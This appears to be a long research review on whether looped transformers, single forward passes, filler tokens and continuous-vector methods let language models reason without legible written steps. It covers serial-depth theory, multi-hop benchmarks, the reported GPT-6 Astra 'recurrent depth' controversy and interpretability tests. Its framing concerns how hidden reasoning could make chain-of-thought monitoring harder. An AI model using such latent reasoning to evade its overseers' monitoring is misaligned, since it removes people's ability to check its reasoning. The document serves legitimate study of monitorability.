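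It is still unclear whether Ouro uses intermediate results when it does arithmetic. Shalev Merin wrote word problems whose answer was a + b − c, such as receiving some stickers and then using a few. Traces of a + b were readable in Ouro-1.4B just before the last digit of the answer. But replacing these traces with ones from another problem changed the digit in only about 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. The traces might also come from adding c back to the finished answer, which gives the same number.

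### A chain in a small looped model

The best evidence for a latent chain of thought in a looped transformer comes from a much smaller network trained for the purpose. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* studies a model with four repeated layers and a vocabulary of 217 tokens. Its training data consists of made-up facts, each leading from one entity to another. A prompt gives a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model must name the final entity. During training on these questions, the model never sees the entities in between.

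Linear probes could read the intermediate entities in the right order as the rounds went on. To test whether the model used these entities, the researchers ran it on chains of ten facts and replaced the part of the hidden state that represented the current entity with the corresponding part from another chain. When they did this in any of rounds 2 to 5, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79–97% of cases, which was 68 to 82 percentage points more often than after a random change of the same size.

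They also used replacements from chains that reached the same entity by another route. These left the answer unchanged in more than 99.5% of cases. Later rounds therefore depended almost entirely on which entity the model had reached, rather than on the route, much as the next line of a calculation depends on the last result.

This experiment supports presence, order and use together. It also shows that one round can cover more than one step. One round after a replacement, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed to match, and the third had changed in 31–71% of cases, so the four layers in a round could work through two or three facts. The Huginn study took only one reading per round and could easily have missed such steps.

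Another experiment in the same paper shows why order alone would not have been enough. The researchers trained looped models on invented biographies and measured how well they could read a single fact, such as a person's birthplace, from the models after each round. When the biographies covered 100,000 people, a model with four rounds reached 95% of its final score after about 3.8 rounds, and a model with eight rounds reached that level after about 6.7. Recalling one fact needs no intermediate result, but the models spread the recall over most of their rounds. When the researchers trained similar models to give the answer after every round, the facts became readable in the first round.

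Even training on two-hop questions doesn't guarantee a good chain. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer with two rounds, which should have found the middle term in the first and the answer in the second. Its accuracy on new combinations of facts was far from perfect. The main problem was that the first round produced the middle term in a form the second couldn't use well, and a simple change to the hidden states at that position removed most of the errors. A written chain avoids this problem because the middle term returns to the first layer as an ordinary token.

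### Simulating a chain of thought

Theory also gives a reason to expect chains in looped models. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues proved that looped transformers can simulate written chain of thought. For any ordinary transformer, with a fixed prompt length and a fixed number m of written tokens, some looped transformer gives the same output after m rounds as the ordinary one gives after writing m tokens.

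The theorem requires the looped group to have L layers plus a small constant number, a few more attention heads, and slightly longer hidden states, with the extra length growing as the logarithm of n + m. The input must also end with m blank tokens. Each round can then do the work of one complete forward pass and store the resulting token in the next blank position.

Huginn's repeated group has only four layers, so the theorem shows at most that Huginn could imitate the written reasoning of a model with fewer than four layers. Lu and colleagues' prompts also lacked the blank tokens that the theorem assumes. Ouro's repeated group of 48 layers is much closer to what the theorem requires.

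The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Training adjusts weights to predict text well, and it may produce different ones that give the same answers by refinement, memorization or parallel calculation. Deng and colleagues' multiplication experiment showed the same gap between what layers can do and what they learn from ordinary training.

Saunshi and colleagues also found that looped models did nearly as well as ordinary models of the same total depth on artificial reasoning tasks, and that looping helped more with reasoning than with memorization. Shalev Merin cites later research in which looped models reasoned no better than ordinary models of equal depth when both were trained from scratch. We can't tell from either comparison what the looped models compute in each round.

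The same is true of attempts to add loops to an existing model. In *Encode, Think, Decode*, Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) trained a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, to repeat a few of its middle layers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by 28.4% relative to the original model. The repeated layers may be doing the thinking, as the name implies, but accuracy would also rise if they only improved the model's representation of the problem. Blayney and colleagues found that other models with added loops kept the stages of the originals and cycled through the middle ones.

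Loops and written reasoning can also work together. *LoopCoder-v2* proposes that written steps divide a problem into parts, while the loop refines the hidden states behind each step. In its tests on coding models, looping without written reasoning brought only single-digit gains.

### GPT-6 Astra

Looped transformers became a public controversy in September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, and that this could hide some or all of its reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI's example and using far more rounds of looping.

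OpenAI's public replies confirmed less than the report alleged. Kahn reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has, so this rough bound doesn't give a number of layers or rounds. Pachocki promised to share more details about the architecture later.

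Looping would not necessarily hide Astra's chain of thought. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka treats the details of the architecture as rumour and points out that reusing layers "does not by itself suppress visible chain of thought". Reusing layers adds computation before each token, as any extra layer does. A model that does more computation per token may need to produce fewer tokens, but that is equally true of a larger model without loops. Wallstreetcn's account of the article gives an example from OpenAI's previous models. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol's reasoning was hidden.

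According to the same account, OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor in some respects. Raschka found no evidence that looping was the cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

Raschka's comparison is right for a fixed amount of depth, but a looped design makes it easier to add more. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts that Pachocki's statement removes the worst fears about Astra, but still sees the design as a step towards more opaque reasoning. Knowing that a model is looped isn't enough to tell whether Astra's extra rounds, if it has many, contain anything like a chain of thought. Huginn and Ouro are both looped, yet their rounds do quite different things.

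## How many reasoning steps fit in one forward pass

Unlike a looped model, an ordinary transformer can't run extra rounds, so its number of layers limits what it can compute before it produces a token. Serial depth measures this limit as the length of the longest series of operations that must happen one after another. The limit is looser than one might expect, and models usually fail at reasoning well before they reach it.

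### Following a chain of arrows

Suppose a prompt lists the arrows B→E, C→B, D→C and A→D, and asks where we end up if we start at A and follow four arrows. The route is A→D→C→B→E, so the answer is E. The obvious method is to look up one arrow at a time. We can't look up the arrow from D until we know that the arrow from A leads there, so the four lookups have to happen in sequence. If each layer does one lookup, a network with L layers can follow at most L arrows per forward pass. A model that writes "D, C, B, E" needs only one lookup per pass, so the number of arrows it can follow is limited by how much it can write.

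A faster method works on all the arrows at once. In the first layer, each arrow's position looks up the next arrow on the route. The position of A→D reads D→C and stores that two arrows from A lead to C, while the position of C→B reads B→E and stores that two arrows from C lead to E. In the second layer, the position of A→D combines these facts to find that four arrows from A lead to E. Every further layer doubles the distance, so k layers can cover 2^k arrows. Thirty layers could cover about a billion, far more than fit in any prompt.

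A problem can therefore require far fewer serial steps than a person would write down to solve it. But the doubling method works only if the arrows are in the prompt, where every position can work on its own arrow at once, and if each position comes after the ones it reads from. It doesn't obviously help with facts stored in a model's weights, because the model can't look up in parallel what follows from every fact it knows.

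### What written steps add in theory

Computer scientists study these limits by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, whatever the input length, and a polynomial number of gates. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some power of the input length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Roughly, TC0 is what a very wide parallel machine can do in a fixed number of steps. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

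A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, assuming its numerical precision in bits grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC0 is still quite large and includes multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists. It also includes parity, which asks whether a list contains an even number of ones, because majority gates can count the ones in a fixed number of steps. Pan and colleagues therefore err in giving parity as an example of a problem beyond a fixed-depth transformer. Their other example, determining whether two points in a network are connected, is a better one.

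Writing out intermediate steps removes the depth limit of a single forward pass. Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. We can picture each token as recording the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model reads that gate's inputs from the earlier tokens, which takes only a few layers.

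How much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's power depends on the chain's length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a chain adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, and more if it grows in proportion to the input length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result for longer chains, saying that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if the chain can be as long as some power of the input length.

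In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal let the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. With the doubling method, a transformer could then follow a chain of n arrows in roughly log2 n layers. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers therefore have an advantage over written steps when both get the same logarithmic number of steps. A written chain of that length can name only a few letters on the route, while each round of a loop can update every arrow in the prompt.

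### What the theorems leave open

Every problem in TC0 is also in P, but nobody has proved that P contains anything else. If the two classes were the same, being limited to TC0 would not stop a transformer from solving any problem that written steps can solve. Li and colleagues' result is unconditional for transformers with constant precision, because these fall into a smaller class without majority gates. For precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, their conclusion that written steps add power depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 leaves out some of the problems those steps can solve. The claim that no fixed stack of layers can follow arbitrarily long chains of arrows depends on a similar assumption.

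These questions were still open in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta surveyed the field in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They treat it as known that written steps make decoders, the type of transformer in today's language models, strictly more powerful, but the proofs need tighter limits on the model or an extra assumption. Proving that encoders, whose positions can read in both directions, cannot solve a problem would be a "technical breakthrough", because it would also settle hard questions about circuits.

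The more important limitation here is that the theorems are about inputs of unlimited length. If the unproved assumptions hold, any fixed network will eventually fail as the number of arrows grows, but the theorems don't establish whether that happens at 5 arrows or 5 million. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real models have a maximum input length, such as 256,000 tokens. A model with 61 layers could follow dozens of arrows one at a time without contradicting any theorem.

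### Counting operations

Layers are a rough unit of depth, because one design may do more work in each layer than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and operations that can run at the same time count as one step. To add eight numbers, for example, we can add four pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two numbers. This takes seven additions but has a depth of 3. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log2 n, rounded up.

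A tiny network with one input, two groups of four neurons and one output shows how the count works. The first group multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, which gives a depth of 2. The second group multiplies, adds four numbers (which takes two steps) and applies the function, for another 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, for another 3 and a total of 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same kind of count gives a depth of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit that computes the same function might exist.

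Opaque serial depth is the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. Each written token starts the count again, so a model that writes a long chain of thought has the same opaque serial depth as in one forward pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

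depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state and S is the number of tokens in the text, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, processing a text of 262,144 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 18 + 17) = 5,220. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the length of the text adds only 60.

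Most of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, so a depth of 5,220 doesn't mean thousands of reasoning steps. The measure is more useful for comparing models. Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. (They allow different basic operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

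Recurrent layers are an exception because they pass a state from each token to the next without going up a layer, so the longest path grows with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues find Kimi K3's use of such layers somewhat concerning for this reason. The depth of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises a whole block of text up to 48 times, depends on whether people can read its intermediate drafts. If they can, its depth is 23,571, only about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as deep in the worst case, though the model normally stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

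### When the second fact comes too late

A model can have enough layers and still fail because its knowledge is in the wrong ones. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this with 82,020 two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they removed prompts that a model could still complete correctly without the song's title or without the words "the performer of".

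They used Patchscopes, which has the model describe one of its own hidden states, on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the middle term first became readable at layer 7.7 on average, at the end of the song's title. The answer became readable at layer 16.9 on average, at the last token. These averages cover only prompts that the model completed correctly, and of those, only the ones where Patchscopes found the name (49% for the middle term and 71% for the answer).

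Biran and colleagues also collected prompts where a model could produce each fact separately but could not combine them. In four of the six models, the middle term appeared at a later layer in these failures than in the successes. Biran and colleagues suggest that by the time the model reaches "Lennon", the layers that store who Lennon's spouse was may already have run.

Back-patching tests this by taking the hidden state from a later layer, putting it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and letting the model continue from there. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer.

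That figure is generous, because it counts a success if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Back-patching also both gives the model access to facts in lower layers and lets it run more layers in total, so we can't tell which of these repaired the answer. Pan and colleagues describe a more permanent repair by another team, which added connections that let lower layers read from higher layers at other positions. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with several hops.

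How a model learned its facts also affects whether it can combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorized the combinations. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Both kinds of question have two hops, so a shortage of layers can't fully explain the failure.

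The compositionality gap is the difference between a model's ability to recall facts and its ability to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the term to Press and colleagues. The gap is still wide in small models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters recalled nearly every fact in 20 two-hop chains but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. They often stopped at the middle term, for instance answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

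Even facts in the prompt can be hard to combine. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to follow a link in the text to find a person's birth year. Most did little better than random guessing, and signs of success first appeared in transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

### Measurements without written reasoning

Much larger models do better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required models to answer immediately. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The facts in each question are unrelated enough to make a memorized shortcut unlikely, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reports these scores:

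| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini scores are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted answers that came with reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have gone unreported.

Two comparisons suggest that much of the difficulty comes from having to do the steps in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, in 85.7% of cases, but it could name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum in only 7.3%. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own, though the mix of facts differed slightly between the two tests. Models were also better at adding the answers to N separate questions than at answering one question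 with N hops, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly. This fits both explanations above. Attention can retrieve facts from the prompt at any layer, and having the facts there allows parallel methods such as doubling. Repeating the tables also lets every entry in the second copy attend to all the entries in the first.

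GPT-6 Astra is considerably better at this than earlier models. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new prompts, which rules out the possibility that Astra had seen them in training. One group of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person after whom a city's airport is named. Each row of the table describes the city less directly than the row above:

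| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The percentages come from 20 or 50 attempts each, so the difference between 70% and 62% may be due to chance. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly obscure, Astra can do about four or five hops and Sol two or three. OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

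Another common measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied it to easy maths problems, using human times estimated by Claude Opus 4.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* used a larger collection of tests and put Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra also solved 77% of Greenblatt's maths problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 39%.

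The estimate of 8 minutes to an hour is weakly supported. Astra scored so well on the existing tests that the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed it would fail them all. Without these, their best estimate was 2.5 hours, with no upper limit. One commenter argued that Astra has no well-defined time horizon because its success depends little on how long a task takes people.

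How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps a model performs in one forward pass. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra solved 78% of chess puzzles but only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles. It was perfect on a lookup task with up to ten hops, yet it often failed Subramani's longer questions, which people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes. When the prompt supplies the links, a model could double the number of hops it covers with each layer, and so cover ten hops in four layers.

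Maarten Baert tried to measure sequential calculation more directly with random programs of many short lines, such as "b = b - d", each of which changes one variable. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Astra could handle programs about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. But Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, so Baert designed stricter versions, and on these its lead over the other models shrank to about a factor of three. One of these versions uses only swaps between variables, but a model could combine the swaps in pairs, as with the arrows, so the number of lines still isn't the number of sequential steps.

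These gains are surprising because OpenAI says its current models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Subramani suggests that looping would help more than the added depth implies, because the model can use its early layers again to retrieve facts stored there. Back-patching gives this idea some support, and *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* reports that the longest chain one small looped model could solve grew with every round, reaching 25 hops after ten rounds. Baert says some looped designs might let early rounds use the results of later rounds at previous tokens, so that depth would grow with the length of the text. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra does this,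 and better training could also have taught it to use its layers more fully.

### Filler tokens

Greenblatt's scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include the gain from filler tokens, which are tokens without useful content placed between the question and the answer. When the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the answer, Gemini's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The same technique improved Astra's score on Greenblatt's maths problems by about 12 percentage points.

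Filler tokens, such as dots, give the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so unlike a written "8", it carries no result back to the bottom layer.

Early experiments found no benefit from filler tokens. Small transformers could learn to use them, but only with special training on problems that divide into parallel parts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large open models benefit without such training. One of its tasks gives equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79, which requires computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers and the alphabet all helped. Filler placed before the question did not,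 as expected, because those positions have no access to text that comes after them.

Without filler, the intermediate results appeared in the logit lens at the answer position, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 dots, the results appeared at the same depths but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote its steps, each result appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The dots thus seem to give an ordinary forward pass more positions to use, but they don't seem to replace written steps.

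Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information it stored at the dots. They replaced what attention reads from the dots with information from a problem with a different value for da. The other problem's answer typically rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking, but it became the output in only 6.4% of cases. The model therefore used the dots but did not rely on them alone.

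Filler adds room for parallel work, but it also helps with a chain of calculations, possibly because it frees up layers. Without filler, a single column has to find the right equations, do the arithmetic and prepare the output. If other columns do some of this work, the calculation can start at an earlier layer, which leaves more layers for the remaining steps.

### Training models to absorb written steps

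In a later version of Deng and colleagues' training method, a model first learns to write out its reasoning steps, then trains on examples that leave out more and more of them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that this can work for a form of parity.

Each input in the problem is a list of numbers that are either 1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of these numbers, and the model has to learn which ones. Standard training methods can't do much better than guessing without an enormous number of examples, but the problem becomes easy to learn when the training data includes written intermediate steps. If k = 4 and the numbers to multiply are −1, 1, −1 and −1, the steps are to multiply the first pair to get −1, multiply the second pair to get 1, and multiply those results to get −1.

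The steps form a tree with log2 k levels. Training starts with all the steps visible, then hides them one level at a time, from the lowest up, until only the answer is left. Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer with log2 k layers trained this way learns to compute one level of the tree in each layer, in order from the bottom layer up. Training can therefore produce an ordered computation across layers, without anyone choosing the weights by hand.

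The network in the proof is much simpler than a language model. Each layer has one attention head and a fixed nonlinear function, and a special mask controls which positions the head can read. The hidden steps also leave blank positions, which the network uses as scratch space, much as larger models use filler tokens. Ordinary training may not produce such a computation. Pan and colleagues describe research in which the amount of data needed to learn k-hop questions without written steps grew exponentially with k, though training on easier questions first reduced that amount considerably.

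Sheffield and colleagues point out that absorbing written steps doesn't increase a model's serial depth. For parity with k = 1,024, ten layers can replace 1,023 written products because products on the same level don't depend on each other. If each step needs the result of the one before and no parallel method exists, ten layers can absorb only as many steps as they can carry out in sequence.

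## How depth differs from a written sequence as a record of reasoning

A model that has learned to do in its layers the steps it used to write out may give the same answers as before, but it leaves much less for a person to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a transformer as having two time dimensions, one across the layers and one across the text. A calculation can proceed along either, but steps between layers and steps in the text pass on different amounts of information and are not equally easy to check.

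### One token or several candidates

Suppose that partway through a sum, a model gives "8" a probability of 55% and "9" 45%. A written token records only one choice, which carries at most about 17 bits, so if the model writes "8", only the "8" reaches the first layer at the next token position. A hidden state can represent both numbers, and a later layer could rule one of them out.

Committing to a token also has the advantage of removing small errors at each step. If a hidden state represents mostly "8" and a little "9", later layers may amplify the error. Every written "8" has the same embedding, so writing "8" removes the trace of "9". A large error, such as writing "9", stays in the text unless the model corrects it later.

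Hidden states don't seem to hold many unrelated options. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and applied the Jacobian lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words up to that comma ranked in the top 25 anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two did in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared once Claude had processed the first few, including words that came later. The researchers think Claude was representing the category rather than 80 separate animals. Ten digits in a lens's output might likewise mean only that the model is predicting some digit.

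A model may also settle on one option without writing anything. In another experiment, the researchers took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two, such as 60% of one country and 40% of another. In the early layers, the hidden state changed in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way up, it was close to what one of the countries would have produced alone, and it switched sharply from one to the other as the proportions changed. The model has little need to represent both countries in a sentence about travel, so reasoning may work differently. But the experiment shows that a model doesn't necessarily keep two options open, even when a vector can represent both.

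### Which layers can use a step

After a model writes "8", every layer at later positions can use it as often as needed. If a hidden 8 first appears in layer 30 of a 60-layer network, only layers 31 to 60 can use it. This is why a model can fail a two-hop question when it computes the intermediate answer too late.

Hidden results may also compete for space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did a calculation in its hidden states while copying a sentence, the answer reached the lens's top five in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when Gurnee and colleagues also asked it to concentrate on something unrelated, such as citrus fruits. The fruit and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. A written number stays in the text whatever the model does next, although attention may fail to retrieve it if the text is long.

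### The same weights or different ones

Each written step uses the whole network again, so a model that can add two numbers can add a hundred numbers by writing a running total after each one. Within a single pass, a second addition that depends on the first has to happen in later layers, which have their own weights, so the model must have learned to add there too.

The sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 contains two additions, and they look different inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first seems to happen outside J-space, but the second was more visible in Gurnee and colleagues' attribution graph. The node for 42 fed into the node for 49, and swapping the 7 for another number made the corresponding answer much more likely, though 49 remained the most likely. The model may add in different ways at different depths, or the lens may detect one addition better than the other.

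Layers are also harder to read than written text because each layer has its own weights. The vector that represents 8 can therefore change from layer to layer, while the token "8" has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

### Sentences and lists of words

Anyone can read a written step such as "3 + 5 = 8" without special tools, and everyone sees the same line. A lens applied to a layer gives a list of words with no grammar, and the list depends on which lens is used. A list containing 5, 8 and 13 doesn't show whether the model added 5 and 8 or subtracted 5 from 13.

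One experiment shows how much the missing grammar can matter. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the Jacobian lens's output. They also used a linear probe that distinguished real Python code from other code, after removing the probe's component in J-space. This probe responded to real Python code but hardly to the instruction, so the rest of the hidden state apparently still represented the code as JavaScript. The lens can show "python" for both "this is Python" and "imagine that this is Python", which are different sentences in a written chain of thought.

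### Continuous vectors as extra tokens

Some models reason in a sequence without writing words. Coconut, a method from 2024, takes the last hidden state and feeds it back in as the next input. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) summarizes the argument for it, which is that such a vector can keep alternative lines of reasoning open before the model commits to one. In the notation used above, the two kinds of step are

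written step: next input = embedding of the chosen token

continuous step: next input = h_L

This removes the 17-bit limit, but the steps still form a sequence. Each vector comes from a complete forward pass and enters the bottom of a new column. Six vectors can lengthen the longest path to the answer by up to 6L layers, just as six written tokens would. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) classifies methods that produce such vectors one at a time as "horizontal", not "vertical". Both kinds count as latent reasoning, so evidence that a model reasons in continuous vectors is not evidence that its layers form a chain.

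Researchers have studied these vectors in a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained with a method called CODI. The model learned to solve problems both with written steps and with six continuous vectors. Training also pushed the hidden states just before the answer to be similar in both cases. On GSM8K, the model scored 36.7% when it answered directly, 41.6% with the vectors and 42.1% with written steps.

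One test problem describes a team of 3 people that recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. This pattern held across 1,000 problems made from 20 templates. The final answer did not appear in the vectors, because the written solutions used in training left out the last step.

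To test whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate values, but if the values differed, it fell for the third and fifth vectors only. Putting a different value into the fifth vector produced the matching answer more often than a random vector did, though not very often. The original question remained in the prompt, so the model could partly work out the old answer from it.

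The researchers also removed the specific numbers from the model's representation of the question, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The problem's own vectors did no better, so the vectors seem to carry the intermediate values and little else that helps solve the problem.

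This is good evidence for a latent chain of thought, but the chain runs across positions. The 8 and the 16 come from different forward passes, and the 8 goes back to the bottom layer before the 16 appears. In a chain through depth, both would appear in the same pass, at different layers. The model also learned from written solutions to the same problems, which may explain why its vectors are easy to read.

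Results from other vector-based models are less clear. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes research in which latent steps had different functions, and adding more steps did not have the same effect as adding uniform depth. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* reports that in studies of language, chess and visual tasks, changing the vectors often had a limited effect. A sequence of vectors, like a stack of layers, can therefore include steps that contribute little or nothing.

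### How much more than a token the vectors carry

A newer system makes it possible to test whether the extra capacity matters. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, trained models that switch between writing text and producing continuous vectors. A small added network converts each last hidden state h into the next input:

next input = h + W_2 σ(W_1 h)

W_1 and W_2 are learned matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Early in training, the researchers took written solutions, marked some passages to be represented as vectors, and trained the added network to match the embeddings of the original tokens, so they can read a vector by finding the token with the nearest embedding.

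They then interfered with the vectors while the models solved MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems:

| Change to the vectors | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Accuracy, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Nearest token's embedding in place of each vector | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Vectors shuffled within each passage | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Vectors from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
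| Random tokens' embeddings | 41.2% | 44.6% |

The models do use the vectors, since swapping in vectors from another problem cut accuracy almost in half. But replacing each vector with its nearest token made the smaller model solve only ten fewer problems out of 500, and the larger one five fewer. A single token per step could therefore carry nearly everything that mattered for these answers, so keeping several options open has little advantage here, if any.

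This may be because training pulled the vectors towards ordinary tokens. Coconut's vectors have no such target, so they could carry more information. But with the same 14-billion-parameter base model, Coconut scored only 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 84.2% for the hybrid model after its first stage of training. A text-only agent trained with reinforcement learning reached 87.4%, almost the same as the finished hybrid model. The hybrid models' main advantage was that they needed far fewer steps in total.

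*J-CoT* (2026) proposes another compromise, in which the model passes on an amount for each word in its vocabulary, for example 0.55 of "8" and 0.45 of "9". This would keep both candidates and let a person read them, but the steps would again form a sequence.

### How much of the computation J-space covers

The fifth premise of the chain-of-thought reading, coverage, is that the readable steps account for most of what determines the answer. J-space seems at first to fall far short of this. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 25 or so active J-lens vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the hidden states than the same number of random directions did. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens yielded almost nothing meaningful.

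Much of what lies outside J-space may have little to do with reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into a large dictionary of features. Many of those features dealt with syntax and bookkeeping, which a reader would not need to follow an argument. One responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to section headings.

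But some tasks also use meaningful quantities that the lens doesn't show. The researchers gave Claude passages whose lines all had about the same width and asked it to continue them. To break a line in the right place, Claude must track how many characters the line already has. It did this well, although no numbers appeared in the lens's output. The researchers then tried to change the count by swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, but the line breaks didn't move.

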